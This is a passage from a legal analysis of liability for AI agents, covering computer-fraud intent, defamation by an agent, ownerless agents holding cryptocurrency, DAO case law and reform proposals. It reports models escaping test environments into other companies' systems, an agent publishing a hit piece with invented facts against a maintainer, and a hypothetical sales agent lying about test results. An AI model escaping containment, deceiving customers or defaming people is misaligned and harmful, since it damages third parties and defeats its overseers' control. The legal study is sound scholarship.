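The nearest American precedent is almost as old as the CFAA. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the early internet to show how poor computer security was. He designed it to spread without attracting attention. To limit its spread, he programmed it to check whether a computer already had a copy, but to ignore the result one time in seven in case an administrator had programmed the computer to falsely report having one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but they got through too late.

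A jury convicted Robert Morris under an early version of the damage clause in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He appealed, arguing that he had never intended any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

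*Morris* rules out some of the excuses that an AI company might offer. Morris was convicted even though he did not choose which computers his worm would enter, was not controlling it when it entered them, and did not expect it to behave as it did. Researchers who release an AI agent onto the internet to break into whatever it can are in the same position, even if they never learn the victims' names.

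But Morris intended his worm to enter computers that he had no right to use, and only the harm it caused surprised him. A laboratory that meant its model to stay in a practice network did not intend even the entry, so *Morris* does not provide a basis for finding that the laboratory had the required intent.

### Why recklessness is not enough

An AI company may well be reckless if it has seen its model leave a test environment and runs the same test again without better barriers. Recklessness is the standard in section 1030(a)(5)(B).

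Clause (B), however, applies recklessness only to the damage. The defendant must first have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. If a laboratory's staff foresee a one-in-ten chance that the model will get out and delete a stranger's files, they are reckless about both the entry and the deletion, but clause (B) doesn't cover them because they didn't intend the entry. Clause (C) requires no mental state about the damage, but it also requires intentional access. Clause (A) doesn't require access, and a laboratory may well know that its system transmits commands, but the clause requires intent to cause damage, which nobody at the laboratory has.

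A person who deliberately enters a system and carelessly deletes a file can go to prison, while a company whose careless test leads to both the entry and the deletion has not broken any of these clauses. The rule made sense in 1986, when careless access mostly meant a clerk opening the wrong file and Congress had no reason to consider that carelessness could lead to a skilled break-in.

Neither willful blindness nor California's bar on blaming an AI system's autonomy supplies the missing intent.

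As with the trading firm's spoofing, the legal position changes once somebody reads the logs. If an engineer sees in them that the model is inside another company's system and lets it continue, a jury could find that any further access was intentional.

### The same tool, two results

Perplexity clearly acted with intent, since it knew that Amazon objected and updated its software to get past Amazon's block, but the Ninth Circuit thought it had probably not accessed anything. A laboratory whose model escapes a test is in nearly the opposite position. It probably has accessed a computer, in the sense that its machines contacted the victim's, but it may not have intended to.

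Treating the AI agent as a tool works well in the shopping case because a person wanted it to go where it went. The user told the Assistant to shop on Amazon, so Smith could set the software aside and find intent in the user. Hinderaker's question about whether an AI agent ever has intent could therefore go unanswered. When a model breaks into a company during a test, the researchers wanted something else and did not intend the break-in. The model is still a tool, but a burglary statute does not cover someone whose tool broke in by accident.

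The victims still have options outside the CFAA. A company that spends $400,000 cleaning up after such a break-in could sue for negligence. It might avoid the usual obstacle to claims for purely financial loss by arguing that the intrusion damaged its property. A developer that wants to keep its customers and avoid a trial also has good reasons to pay.

By early December 2026, prosecutors did not appear to have charged anyone over the July incidents, and no victim appeared to have sued. The FTC is investigating both companies, but it enforces consumer and competition law and cannot bring charges under the CFAA.

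Executive Order 14409, the June order on hacking with AI agents, does not change this. President Trump issued it before the disclosures, and it can only set prosecutors' priorities, because only Congress can create a federal crime. The order targets people who use an agent to get data for a criminal purpose, and the CFAA already covers them.

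## AI agents with no identifiable owner

Someone harmed by an AI agent cannot sue its developer, deployer or user without knowing who they are. The person running the agent may be anonymous or dead, or the agent may pay its own bills after everyone has stopped supervising it. One law professor argues that American company law allows software to run a company that nobody owns.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

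Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun used an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to offer the project a small change to make its code faster, and Shambaugh turned it down. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and that he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

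The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online supported the agent. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

The agent's operator eventually came forward, but only anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator described the agent as a social experiment in fixing scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, keep a blog and handle comments itself, often replying to it with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God!" and contained an instruction not to back down, but none to attack anyone. The operator had also switched between models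 from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing.

Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh found that the agent was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in, which suggests that no human was typing. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while posing as an AI.

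### What he could have sued for

Shambaugh's most obvious claim is defamation. An accusation of prejudice is probably an opinion, which American law protects, so he would have to rely on the invented facts and show that they damaged his reputation. If a court treated him as a private individual, he would usually only have to show that the operator was careless. The operator's own statement is good evidence of that, because they gave an agent a public blog and did not read what it published. He would have to prove actual malice if the court treated him as a public figure in the dispute, and that is difficult when the operator had not read the post.

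But the operator did learn about the post, and kept the agent running for six days afterwards. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person publishes a defamatory statement if he knows it is on property he controls and unreasonably fails to remove it. In a 1952 California case, the court applied this idea to a tavern that had left a message about a woman on its lavatory wall. A blog post is easier to remove than writing on a wall, so Shambaugh would have a decent argument that the operator became responsible for the post even if the agent wrote it unprompted.

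Shambaugh would still have to find the operator. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies to identify him. GitHub might have an email address and IP addresses, and the model providers might have payment details. Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, courts usually want to see evidence for the claim before they order companies to identify someone. Shambaugh had already found clues to the operator's location, which he chose not to publish, so he might well have succeeded. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He does not appear to have sued.

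### Agents with their own money

An operator who pays by card leaves a payment record, but an agent can also hold cryptocurrency. A digital wallet needs only a private key, a secret code that authorises payments, and software can store that key. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) argued that Bitcoin allowed software to do business on its own account, without a bank or financial ties to any existing person. Such a program could earn coins by selling a service and use them to rent its server.

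In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, and admirers later gave it other tokens. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, set up a non-profit organisation to look after its assets, so there are still people a court could order to hand them over.

Since software cannot own anything, the coins in an agent's wallet probably belong to whoever set it up, or to that person's heirs. If the shopkeeper dies on Friday and her AI agent orders $3,000 of rucksacks on Saturday, her executor could adopt the order, or refuse it and argue that a dead woman cannot make a contract. The wholesaler would reply that the account still looked valid. Her estate remains liable if she set the agent up carelessly, and an executor who discovers it and leaves it running may be personally at fault. The law is harder to apply if no heir knows that the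 agent exists and it earns enough to keep running.

### A company with no members

Bayern, who teaches law at Florida State University, also proposed a way to give such software a legal existence. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a flexible kind of American company whose owners, called members, are generally not liable for its debts. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

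1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program's hardware and any rights in its software to the company.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

The company is a legal person, even though the program that controls it is not. The company can buy a house, hire a lawyer or sign a contract. Laws like Utah's that deny legal personhood to AI may therefore not prevent a program from doing these things through a company.

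Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, objects to the last step. He points out that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and argues that a company without members stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the detailed rules on dissolution, and that several states allow LLCs to exist without members for a while. Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but its operating agreement can change that period. Virginia sets no default time limit. Even dissolution only starts the winding up of the company's affairs, which can take years and which an algorithm might handle.

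If a state requires an LLC to have members, the founder can create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no, so that the members could not realistically interfere.

Scherer also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern's best reply is that a court may face the question only after the company has done business. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover eight months later that no human owns the company. A judge who declared the company invalid would have to decide who gets a house now worth $390,000, although the seller received full payment and nobody has suffered a loss. Bayern adds that one willing state would be enough, because other states generally leave a company's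 internal affairs to the law of the state that created it (Bayern, 2019).

This is a strong reading of the statutes. Even LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities*, which warns that the survival of the human race may depend on stopping the technique, accepts that it can give an algorithm legal personhood. But no court appears to have ruled on the technique, and Bayern's example is unusually sympathetic. A judge would be much less patient with a company that had defrauded pensioners. The state can ask a court to dissolve an LLC that breaks the law, and Bayern accepts that the company in his example would be open to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution like any other.

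The founder might also be liable. An LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongdoing, so a founder who knowingly released a dangerous program could be liable. If the founder secretly kept taking the profits, a court could disregard the paperwork and treat the company as the founder's own. Finding the founder would be difficult, however, because operating agreements are private, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a federal duty to report who owns or controls them.

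A victim of Bayern's company is in some ways better off than Shambaugh, because the company has a name, an address for legal papers and perhaps some money. She could enforce a contract against it, but a fraud claim would be harder because nobody inside the company has a state of mind that a court could attribute to it. Bayern mentions this problem but does not resolve it.

### Code that nobody can own

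Courts have not yet dealt with an ownerless AI agent, but they have dealt with programs on public blockchains that run without an operator. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, so an onlooker cannot tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with its property, including the programs.

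Six users of the sanctioned programs sued and won in the Fifth Circuit. The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, held that property must be something a person can own. In a 2020 ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, the developers had permanently given up their power to change or remove at least twenty of the programs. After that, nobody could stop anyone else from using those programs, and the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from using them.

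The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, which makes offers on its owner's behalf. Willett answered that an owner can restock, unplug or destroy a vending machine, but nobody could do any of this to the Tornado Cash programs. He also said they were not contracts, because a contract needs two parties and nobody was on the other side. He recognised the danger of technology that nobody controls but said that only Congress could update the statute. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

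The ruling does not protect the people who write such code. American prosecutors had separately charged two of the developers. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges. Willett also left open whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the government could sanction.

### The people around the code

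Two trial judges in California have answered a similar question about other projects, and both found that there were people behind the code. Each case involved a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which holders of a project's digital tokens vote on how to run it.

The company bZeroX ran a platform for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money until August 2021, when it handed control to Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond regulators' reach. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* recounts that the CFTC could not find anyone to accept its lawsuit, so it posted the papers in the website's help chat box and online forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO.

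In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, Orrick (2023) held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which counts as a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The DAO's token holders controlled the keys that could change the code or suspend trading. Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to close. In a separate order, the Commission held the founders, as members of the DAO, liable for its debts (CFTC, 2023).

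Lido DAO pools its users' ether, stakes it to help validate transactions on Ethereum, and keeps part of the reward. Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido's tokens and sued, claiming that Lido should have registered them as securities. A company that appeared in Lido's place argued that Lido was only software and that nobody could sue it. Chhabria (2024) rejected this argument in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* because, according to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 people.

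Under California law, people who run a business together for profit are partners even if they never meant to form a partnership, and each partner is normally liable for all of its debts. Chhabria therefore let Samuels's claims proceed against three large investment firms that had allegedly taken part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against a fourth, which had allegedly done little more than buy tokens. At this stage Chhabria took the allegations as true, and Samuels still had to prove them.

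The case closest to an ordinary injury claim involved the same platform as *Ooki*, under its earlier name. After a hacker tricked a developer and stole users' money, the users sued the DAO's alleged partners for negligence. The judge let part of the case continue, according to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*.

The California rulings are compatible with *Van Loon*. In *Van Loon*, Judge Willett asked whether anyone could own certain code. In the California cases, Judges Orrick and Chhabria asked whether a group of people was using code to run a business. All three judges looked for human control. Willett found none over the unchangeable programs, while Ooki's token holders could suspend trading and Lido's could choose who validated transactions.

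On that test, an AI agent looks much more like a vending machine than Tornado Cash. Ethereum's programs keep running because thousands of independent computers maintain the ledger, and users pay a fee for each transaction. An AI agent needs a computer running a large model, and whoever controls that computer can shut the agent down. But the partnership cases would not help Shambaugh much, because a partnership needs at least two people in business for profit, and his attacker was apparently one person conducting an experiment. That person would be liable only for their own conduct.

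### Stopping an agent and paying its victims

Most AI agents depend on companies that courts can find. A hosting company can switch off the server, a model provider can close the account, and the issuers of the most popular dollar-backed tokens can freeze them. The order in *Ooki* covered any company that hosted the DAO's website or registered its web address, even though the DAO had ignored the case.

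Private victims have less power than the CFTC did. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment over a former client's Yelp reviews, but California's Supreme Court held that she could not force Yelp to remove them. GitHub could probably rely on the same protection if it refused to remove an agent's blog. It could also remove the blog voluntarily, as companies often do when someone shows them a court judgment.

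An order against a website may also leave the software running. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* notes that Orrick did not require anyone to shut down Ooki's blockchain program. Shambaugh similarly points out that AI companies' safeguards don't affect freely available models on people's own computers. An agent that runs such a model on a hidden machine and pays in bitcoin needs no model provider or bank. It still needs an internet connection, but investigators would have to trace that connection first.

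Compensating victims is a bigger problem than stopping the agent. Bitcoin has no issuer that can return it, so a judgment against a wallet is worth little unless someone can obtain the key. The government can sometimes seize cryptocurrency without identifying its owner, but it normally has to connect the money to a crime. If no human had a guilty mind, there may have been no crime. Victims of hit-and-run drivers also struggle to find someone to pay them, but they can often claim on their own insurance.

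## Proposals for replacing the missing mental state

A victim who knows who owns an AI agent can still lose a fraud case if no human intended the fraud. Some proposals from scholars and legislators would change what courts accept as fault or as evidence of fault. Others would require someone to pay regardless of fault, or place legal duties on the AI agent itself.

Suppose the shopkeeper's company also earns commission by finding business customers for a rucksack manufacturer, and uses an AI agent it bought from a developer to sell the rucksacks. A trekking company asks whether they have passed a waterproofing test. The agent's files contain a report that they failed, but it replies that they passed. Nobody has told the agent to lie, and nobody reads its emails. The trekking company pays the manufacturer $100,000 for 1,000 rucksacks, which leak so badly that they are worthless, and the manufacturer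 goes bankrupt.

The trekking company has no contract with the shop, so it cannot sue over a broken promise. It cannot prove fraud either, because nobody at the shop knew about or suspected the false claim. The table shows how each proposal would change the company's position. Under every proposal, the company must also prove that the claim was false and that it lost money by relying on the claim.

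| Proposal | Who would pay | What else the trekking company must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | The shop, the developer or both | Carelessness |
| Presumed intent | The shop, and possibly the developer | That such a lie was a foreseeable result of using the agent |
| Functional intent | The shop, and possibly the developer | That the agent behaved as a person who meant to deceive would |
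| Operational agency | The shop and the developer, in shares | The fault of each, with the agent's design and logs as evidence |
| No autonomy defence | Whoever would be liable anyway | Everything that fraud or negligence already requires |
| Strict liability | Whoever the statute names | Nothing |
| Product liability | The developer | A defect, and usually an injury or damage to property |
| Legal duties for AI agents | Nobody, unless a statute names a payer | That the agent broke its duty |
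| Legal personality | The AI agent, from its own money or insurance | That the agent itself committed fraud |

### Reasonable care

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people who design, deploy and use AI agents to objective standards, which judge conduct rather than state of mind. Courts would then not have to look for intentions that the agents do not have. The EU's ban on market manipulation already does something similar when it judges an order by the signal it sends.

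The most familiar objective standard is reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula in which a person is careless if she omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the developer's published tests show that the agent makes a serious false claim in one large sale out of 500. If a typical loss is $100,000, the expected loss is $200 per large sale. An employee could check each large offer against the files for $10, so the shop was careless not to.

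If the error rate is one in 50,000, however, the expected loss is only $2 per sale. The shop can reasonably skip the $10 check, and the trekking company bears the whole $100,000 loss. A standard of reasonable care therefore compensates victims only when the owner was careless.

In many American states, the trekking company could already sue for negligent misrepresentation, although courts restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. A legislature could relax those restrictions for AI agents without changing the law of fraud.

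The cost of proof is a bigger obstacle. The trekking company would need the test results, the logs and probably an expert for a claim worth $100,000. In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, but the victim would still have had to establish the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

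Ayres and Balkin also apply their approach to defamation. American law requires public figures to prove actual malice because people might otherwise be afraid to discuss public affairs. Software cannot be afraid, so Ayres and Balkin would compare a false statement by a language model to a defective product and ask whether the companies that made the model took reasonable precautions, such as installing filters.

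But a developer can fear lawsuits even if its software can't. If it could be sued for every careless error about a senator, it might stop its model from discussing senators at all, and users would lose true information along with the false. The actual malice rule also comes from the Constitution, so a legislature cannot simply replace it. The product comparison is easier to accept for the shop's sales agent, because false claims about rucksacks don't need constitutional protection.

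### Presumed intent

Another of Ayres and Balkin's objective standards presumes that a person intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of her actions, given what she knew. If the shop knew that its agent sometimes invented test results, a court would treat the shop as having intended the lie to the trekking company.

If the shop can rebut the presumption by showing that nobody there knew about the email, it will almost always win, and the presumption will have little effect. If it cannot rebut the presumption that way, the trekking company only has to show that the lie was foreseeable, which is close to proving negligence. The shop would then face the consequences of fraud, including punitive damages, for carelessness.

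A rebuttable presumption of intent is more useful between these extremes. A court could presume intent once the victim proves that an AI agent told a profitable lie, and let the owner rebut it with evidence of proper testing and monitoring, which the owner has and the victim lacks. But this rule punishes poor record-keeping as if it were dishonesty, so a legislature that adopts it should probably limit damages to the victim's actual loss.

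American prosecutors could not use such a presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the trial judge told a murder jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because jurors might have thought the defendant had to disprove his intent. A jury may infer intent from the evidence, but the judge cannot require it to.

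### Functional intent

Gervais and Nay think courts have always inferred or imputed intent when a rule required it, and they would let the agent's own behaviour satisfy the requirement. They point out that in tort law, a person intends a result if she knows it is substantially certain to follow, even if she doesn't want it.

They propose that courts consider five factors:

- how far the agent chose its own methods
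- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was

Whether an AI agent's conduct counts as intentional could depend on the area of law. A court might find intent in a civil claim but not in a prosecution over the same conduct.

Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents behave this way by asking one to build a web server and then sabotaging its work with missing components, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never substituted a different goal, even when it gave up. It succeeded more often when every kind of failure occurred at once than when the problems were mild, apparently because it abandoned the failing tools and started again with new ones. In another experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence and sometimes used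 deceptive tactics.

The server experiment is good evidence that an agent can pursue a goal, but fraud requires more than a goal. The sales agent was trying to sell rucksacks. If it had misread the failed test as a pass, it would have pursued the sale just as persistently, but its false answer would have been a mistake rather than a lie. To find something like scienter, a court would have to establish that the agent gave a false answer because the true one would have lost it the sale. An expert could check this by running the agent again with a customer who says he doesn't care about waterproofing. If the agent then reports the failed test accurately, it probably didn't misread the result the first time.

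The explanation factor is also doubtful. If nobody can explain what an agent did, that may be a good reason to make its owner produce more evidence, but it does not make the conduct look more deliberate. Gervais and Nay more convincingly suggest that courts could draw conclusions against a defendant who controls a system and cannot reconstruct what it did.

They also consider the objection that an agent with legally recognised intentions is a person under another name. They reply that their approach gives the agent no rights, applies only to particular legal rules, and always leaves a human or company to pay. This answers the objection convincingly, but it does not address fairness to the shop, which would be liable for fraud even though its staff may have done everything right. In effect, functional intent is strict liability for an agent's acts that look deliberate. That may be a reasonable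 rule, since the shop would pay for the same lie by a human salesman, but its supporters should defend it as strict liability.

Gervais and Nay are more cautious about criminal liability. They prefer endangerment offences, which would require prosecutors to prove that a person knowingly exposed others to a substantial and unjustifiable danger. Such an offence would punish the human decision to release a dangerous agent, so courts would not have to decide what the agent intended.

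Nay's idea of giving AI conduct "intentionality scores" comes from a company that sells legal AI and would have a commercial interest in courts needing such scores. A judge should therefore want independent evidence that the scores measure anything. Even then, a jury told that a lie scored 0.8 would still have to decide who should be liable for it.

### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang use similar evidence for a different purpose. Under their approach, a legal fiction they call "operational agency," a court would examine the AI agent after the harm has occurred and use its findings to judge the people behind the agent.

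Under one proposal, a court would treat an AI agent's goals as evidence of what its makers and owners wanted. It would treat the agent's predictions, such as logged warnings and confidence scores, as evidence of what they could have foreseen, and the agent's safeguards as evidence of how careful they were. The court would then draw a graph of who influenced what, and divide the blame among the developer, the deployer and the user.

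Mukherjee and Chang want to spread blame because they worry that it tends to fall on whichever human was closest to the machine, however little control that person had. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been distracted, but she had not designed the car or decided how Uber would test it.

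In the rucksack case, a court might find that the developer had trained the agent to maximise sales and had not made it check factual claims. The court might also find that the agent had logged a warning that its answer contradicted the test report, and that the shop had turned off the alerts. If a jury put 60% of the blame on the shop and 40% on the developer, the shop would owe $60,000 and the developer $40,000.

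This is probably the easiest proposal for a court to adopt, because judges already admit a company's internal documents as evidence of what it knew. It is much less useful for proving fraud. Mukherjee and Chang accept that different goals point to different levels of fault. Designing a system to break copyright protection is evidence of intent, but an instruction to maximise user engagement whatever the consequences suggests only recklessness or negligence. An instruction to sell rucksacks suggests even less fault. Unless the design or the logs show that a human wanted lies or knew about them, the trekking company would have to prove carelessness instead.

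Their treatment of foresight could also go too far. They suggest that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks described in its model's training data. A large language model learns from a good part of the internet, which describes almost every risk, so on this view nearly all harm would be foreseeable. They leave the courts to set limits. Courts could sensibly count only warnings about the kind of act that caused the harm, and ask whether a careful company would have read them. An unread warning would then count only as evidence of negligence.

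### Statutes against the autonomy defence

California has adopted a more modest reform. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or whether somebody else was partly to blame.

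The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no case in which the defence had succeeded, and cites Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt. The California Legislature's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, calls the bill "largely preemptive".

That analysis also explains how the autonomy defence might have worked. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant when an independent event intervenes between the carelessness and the injury. If a company skipped safety tests on its navigation software and a car using the software accelerated into a pedestrian at a road closure, the company could argue that the software's own decision was such an event. The statute prevents the company from making that argument.

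TechNet, an industry group, objected that AB 316 risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that courts might exclude relevant evidence about causation and foreseeability. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The Judiciary Committee had already answered the strict liability objection by noting that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims.

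The statute does not help the trekking company prove fraud. A defence excuses a defendant after the plaintiff has proved her case, but scienter is part of that case. The shop does not have to mention its agent's autonomy and can wait for the trekking company to prove that somebody at the shop knew the claim was false.

In a negligence case, the statute has some effect, but less than its wording suggests. The shop may not argue that the agent caused the loss autonomously, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen that a well-tested agent would misreport a document in its own files. The two arguments use much of the same evidence, and a judge will have to distinguish them. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

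The statute does not apply to prosecutions. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes it as a limit on civil defendants.

No court appears to have applied the statute by early December 2026, but a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November might test it. The suit concerns intrusions by OpenAI's agents into other organisations' computers. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Lansing's *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (2026), the complaint criticises the "rogue" agent story as a self-serving way to disclaim responsibility. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted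 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state is relying on consumer protection law and public nuisance, so it does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusions. If OpenAI blames its agents' autonomy, the parties could dispute whether the new statute applies. The statute covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", which here is the people of California, but the agents broke into computers belonging to particular organisations.

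Utah adopted a similar rule in 2024. A business that breaks one of the state's consumer protection statutes cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the act. However, Utah's main consumer statute prohibits a long list of deceptive practices only when a seller commits them "knowingly or intentionally". If a shop's chatbot misdescribes a rucksack and nobody at the shop knows, the shop cannot blame the chatbot, but the state still has to prove that the shop knew.

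Utah also provides that a person can be guilty of a crime if she commits it with the aid of generative AI, or intentionally prompts or otherwise causes the AI to commit it. This covers the easy case of a user who tells an AI to commit fraud, but not the shop, which told its AI only to make sales.

Texas has moved in the opposite direction. Its AI statute took effect on the same day as California's, and several of its main prohibitions apply only to people who build or use AI with the intent to cause a listed harm, such as unlawful discrimination. They would not cover an AI agent that discriminates without anyone intending it to.

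### Strict liability

A legislature could also remove the requirement to prove fault. Under a strict liability statute for AI agents, the shop would have to pay, however careful it had been, if the trekking company proved that the shop's agent made a false claim and that the company lost $100,000 by relying on it.

Gervais and Nay point to the law on animals as a precedent. Animals pursue goals and adapt to circumstances, but courts have not generally asked what they intended. The keeper of a tiger, or of a dog known to bite, pays for the injuries it causes. Unlike animals, AI agents are designed by companies, and Gervais and Nay consider this a further reason to trace responsibility to humans.

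Strict liability makes even careful businesses pay compensation, which is not punishment, although critics usually object that it is and that it discourages useful technology. At an error rate of one in 50,000, the expected cost of a $100,000 loss is $2 per sale, which the shop can insure against and add to the price. Under a negligence rule, if the shop was careful, one customer in 50,000 bears the full $100,000 loss.

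The objection is more serious when nobody knows the error rate. An insurer cannot easily price the risk of a new AI model, and thousands of shops that use the same model may suffer the same failure in the same week. Gervais and Nay mention compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds, which could spread such losses. A legislature could also cap the amount at first and raise the cap as insurers gain experience.

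Lawmakers must also choose who pays. The shop knows its customers and receives the commission, but the developer can fix the agent. If the shop pays first and can recover from the developer, the trekking company does not have to find out whose mistake it was. This works only if developers can no longer exclude such claims in their standard terms, as they often do now.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A lie that nobody ordered is an unintended action, so the trekking company might be able to sue whoever built the underlying model, depending on how Congress defined a developer. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

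Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a broader push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability, covering users as well as makers. The argument from insurance does not extend to criminal liability, because insurance cannot cover a prison sentence.

### Product liability

Product liability is an existing form of strict liability that applies to manufacturers. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless. However, American courts often judge a design by asking whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

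American judges have often treated software as information or a service, which put it outside product liability rules. That has started to change. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed because they concerned the app's design, including its lack of age checks, and not just what the chatbot had written. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

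Plaintiffs now tend to combine several legal theories. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes Florida's ten-count lawsuit of June 2026, which includes claims of strict liability, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. If the state cannot prove what anyone at OpenAI knew, it can still try to win on strict liability or negligence.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A developer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the software, for example through updates.

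The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

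None of this would help the trekking company. The directive lets only human beings claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, excluding property and data used only for business. Because it does not cover purely financial loss, a walker who lost $1,000 to the same lie would also get nothing. American product liability is similar, as courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law and the law on false statements.

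Product liability was developed for physical harm from products such as exploding bottles and faulty brakes. It suits an AI agent that drives a forklift, but most of the harm that AI agents do in an office is financial. Product liability therefore does not replace the missing mental state in fraud, spoofing or price fixing unless a legislature extends it to financial loss. Extending it would be expensive, because one faulty product can cost thousands of strangers money without injuring any of them.

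### Duties for AI agents

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, even when their users want them to break it. The proposals above all concern what happens after a loss. The four warn of "AI henchmen", agents that would commit any crime for the person in charge. A human employee might refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent has neither unless its developer builds in a substitute. They are especially concerned that governments could use such agents to carry out orders that human officials would refuse.

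One proposal is to place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them full legal persons. For example, an agent could have a duty not to deceive customers but no right to own property or go to court.

If the design works, the sales agent reports the failed test and the trekking company keeps its $100,000, an outcome no liability rule can improve on. If the design fails, the agent has broken its duty but has no money, so the duty alone is not enough to get anyone compensated.

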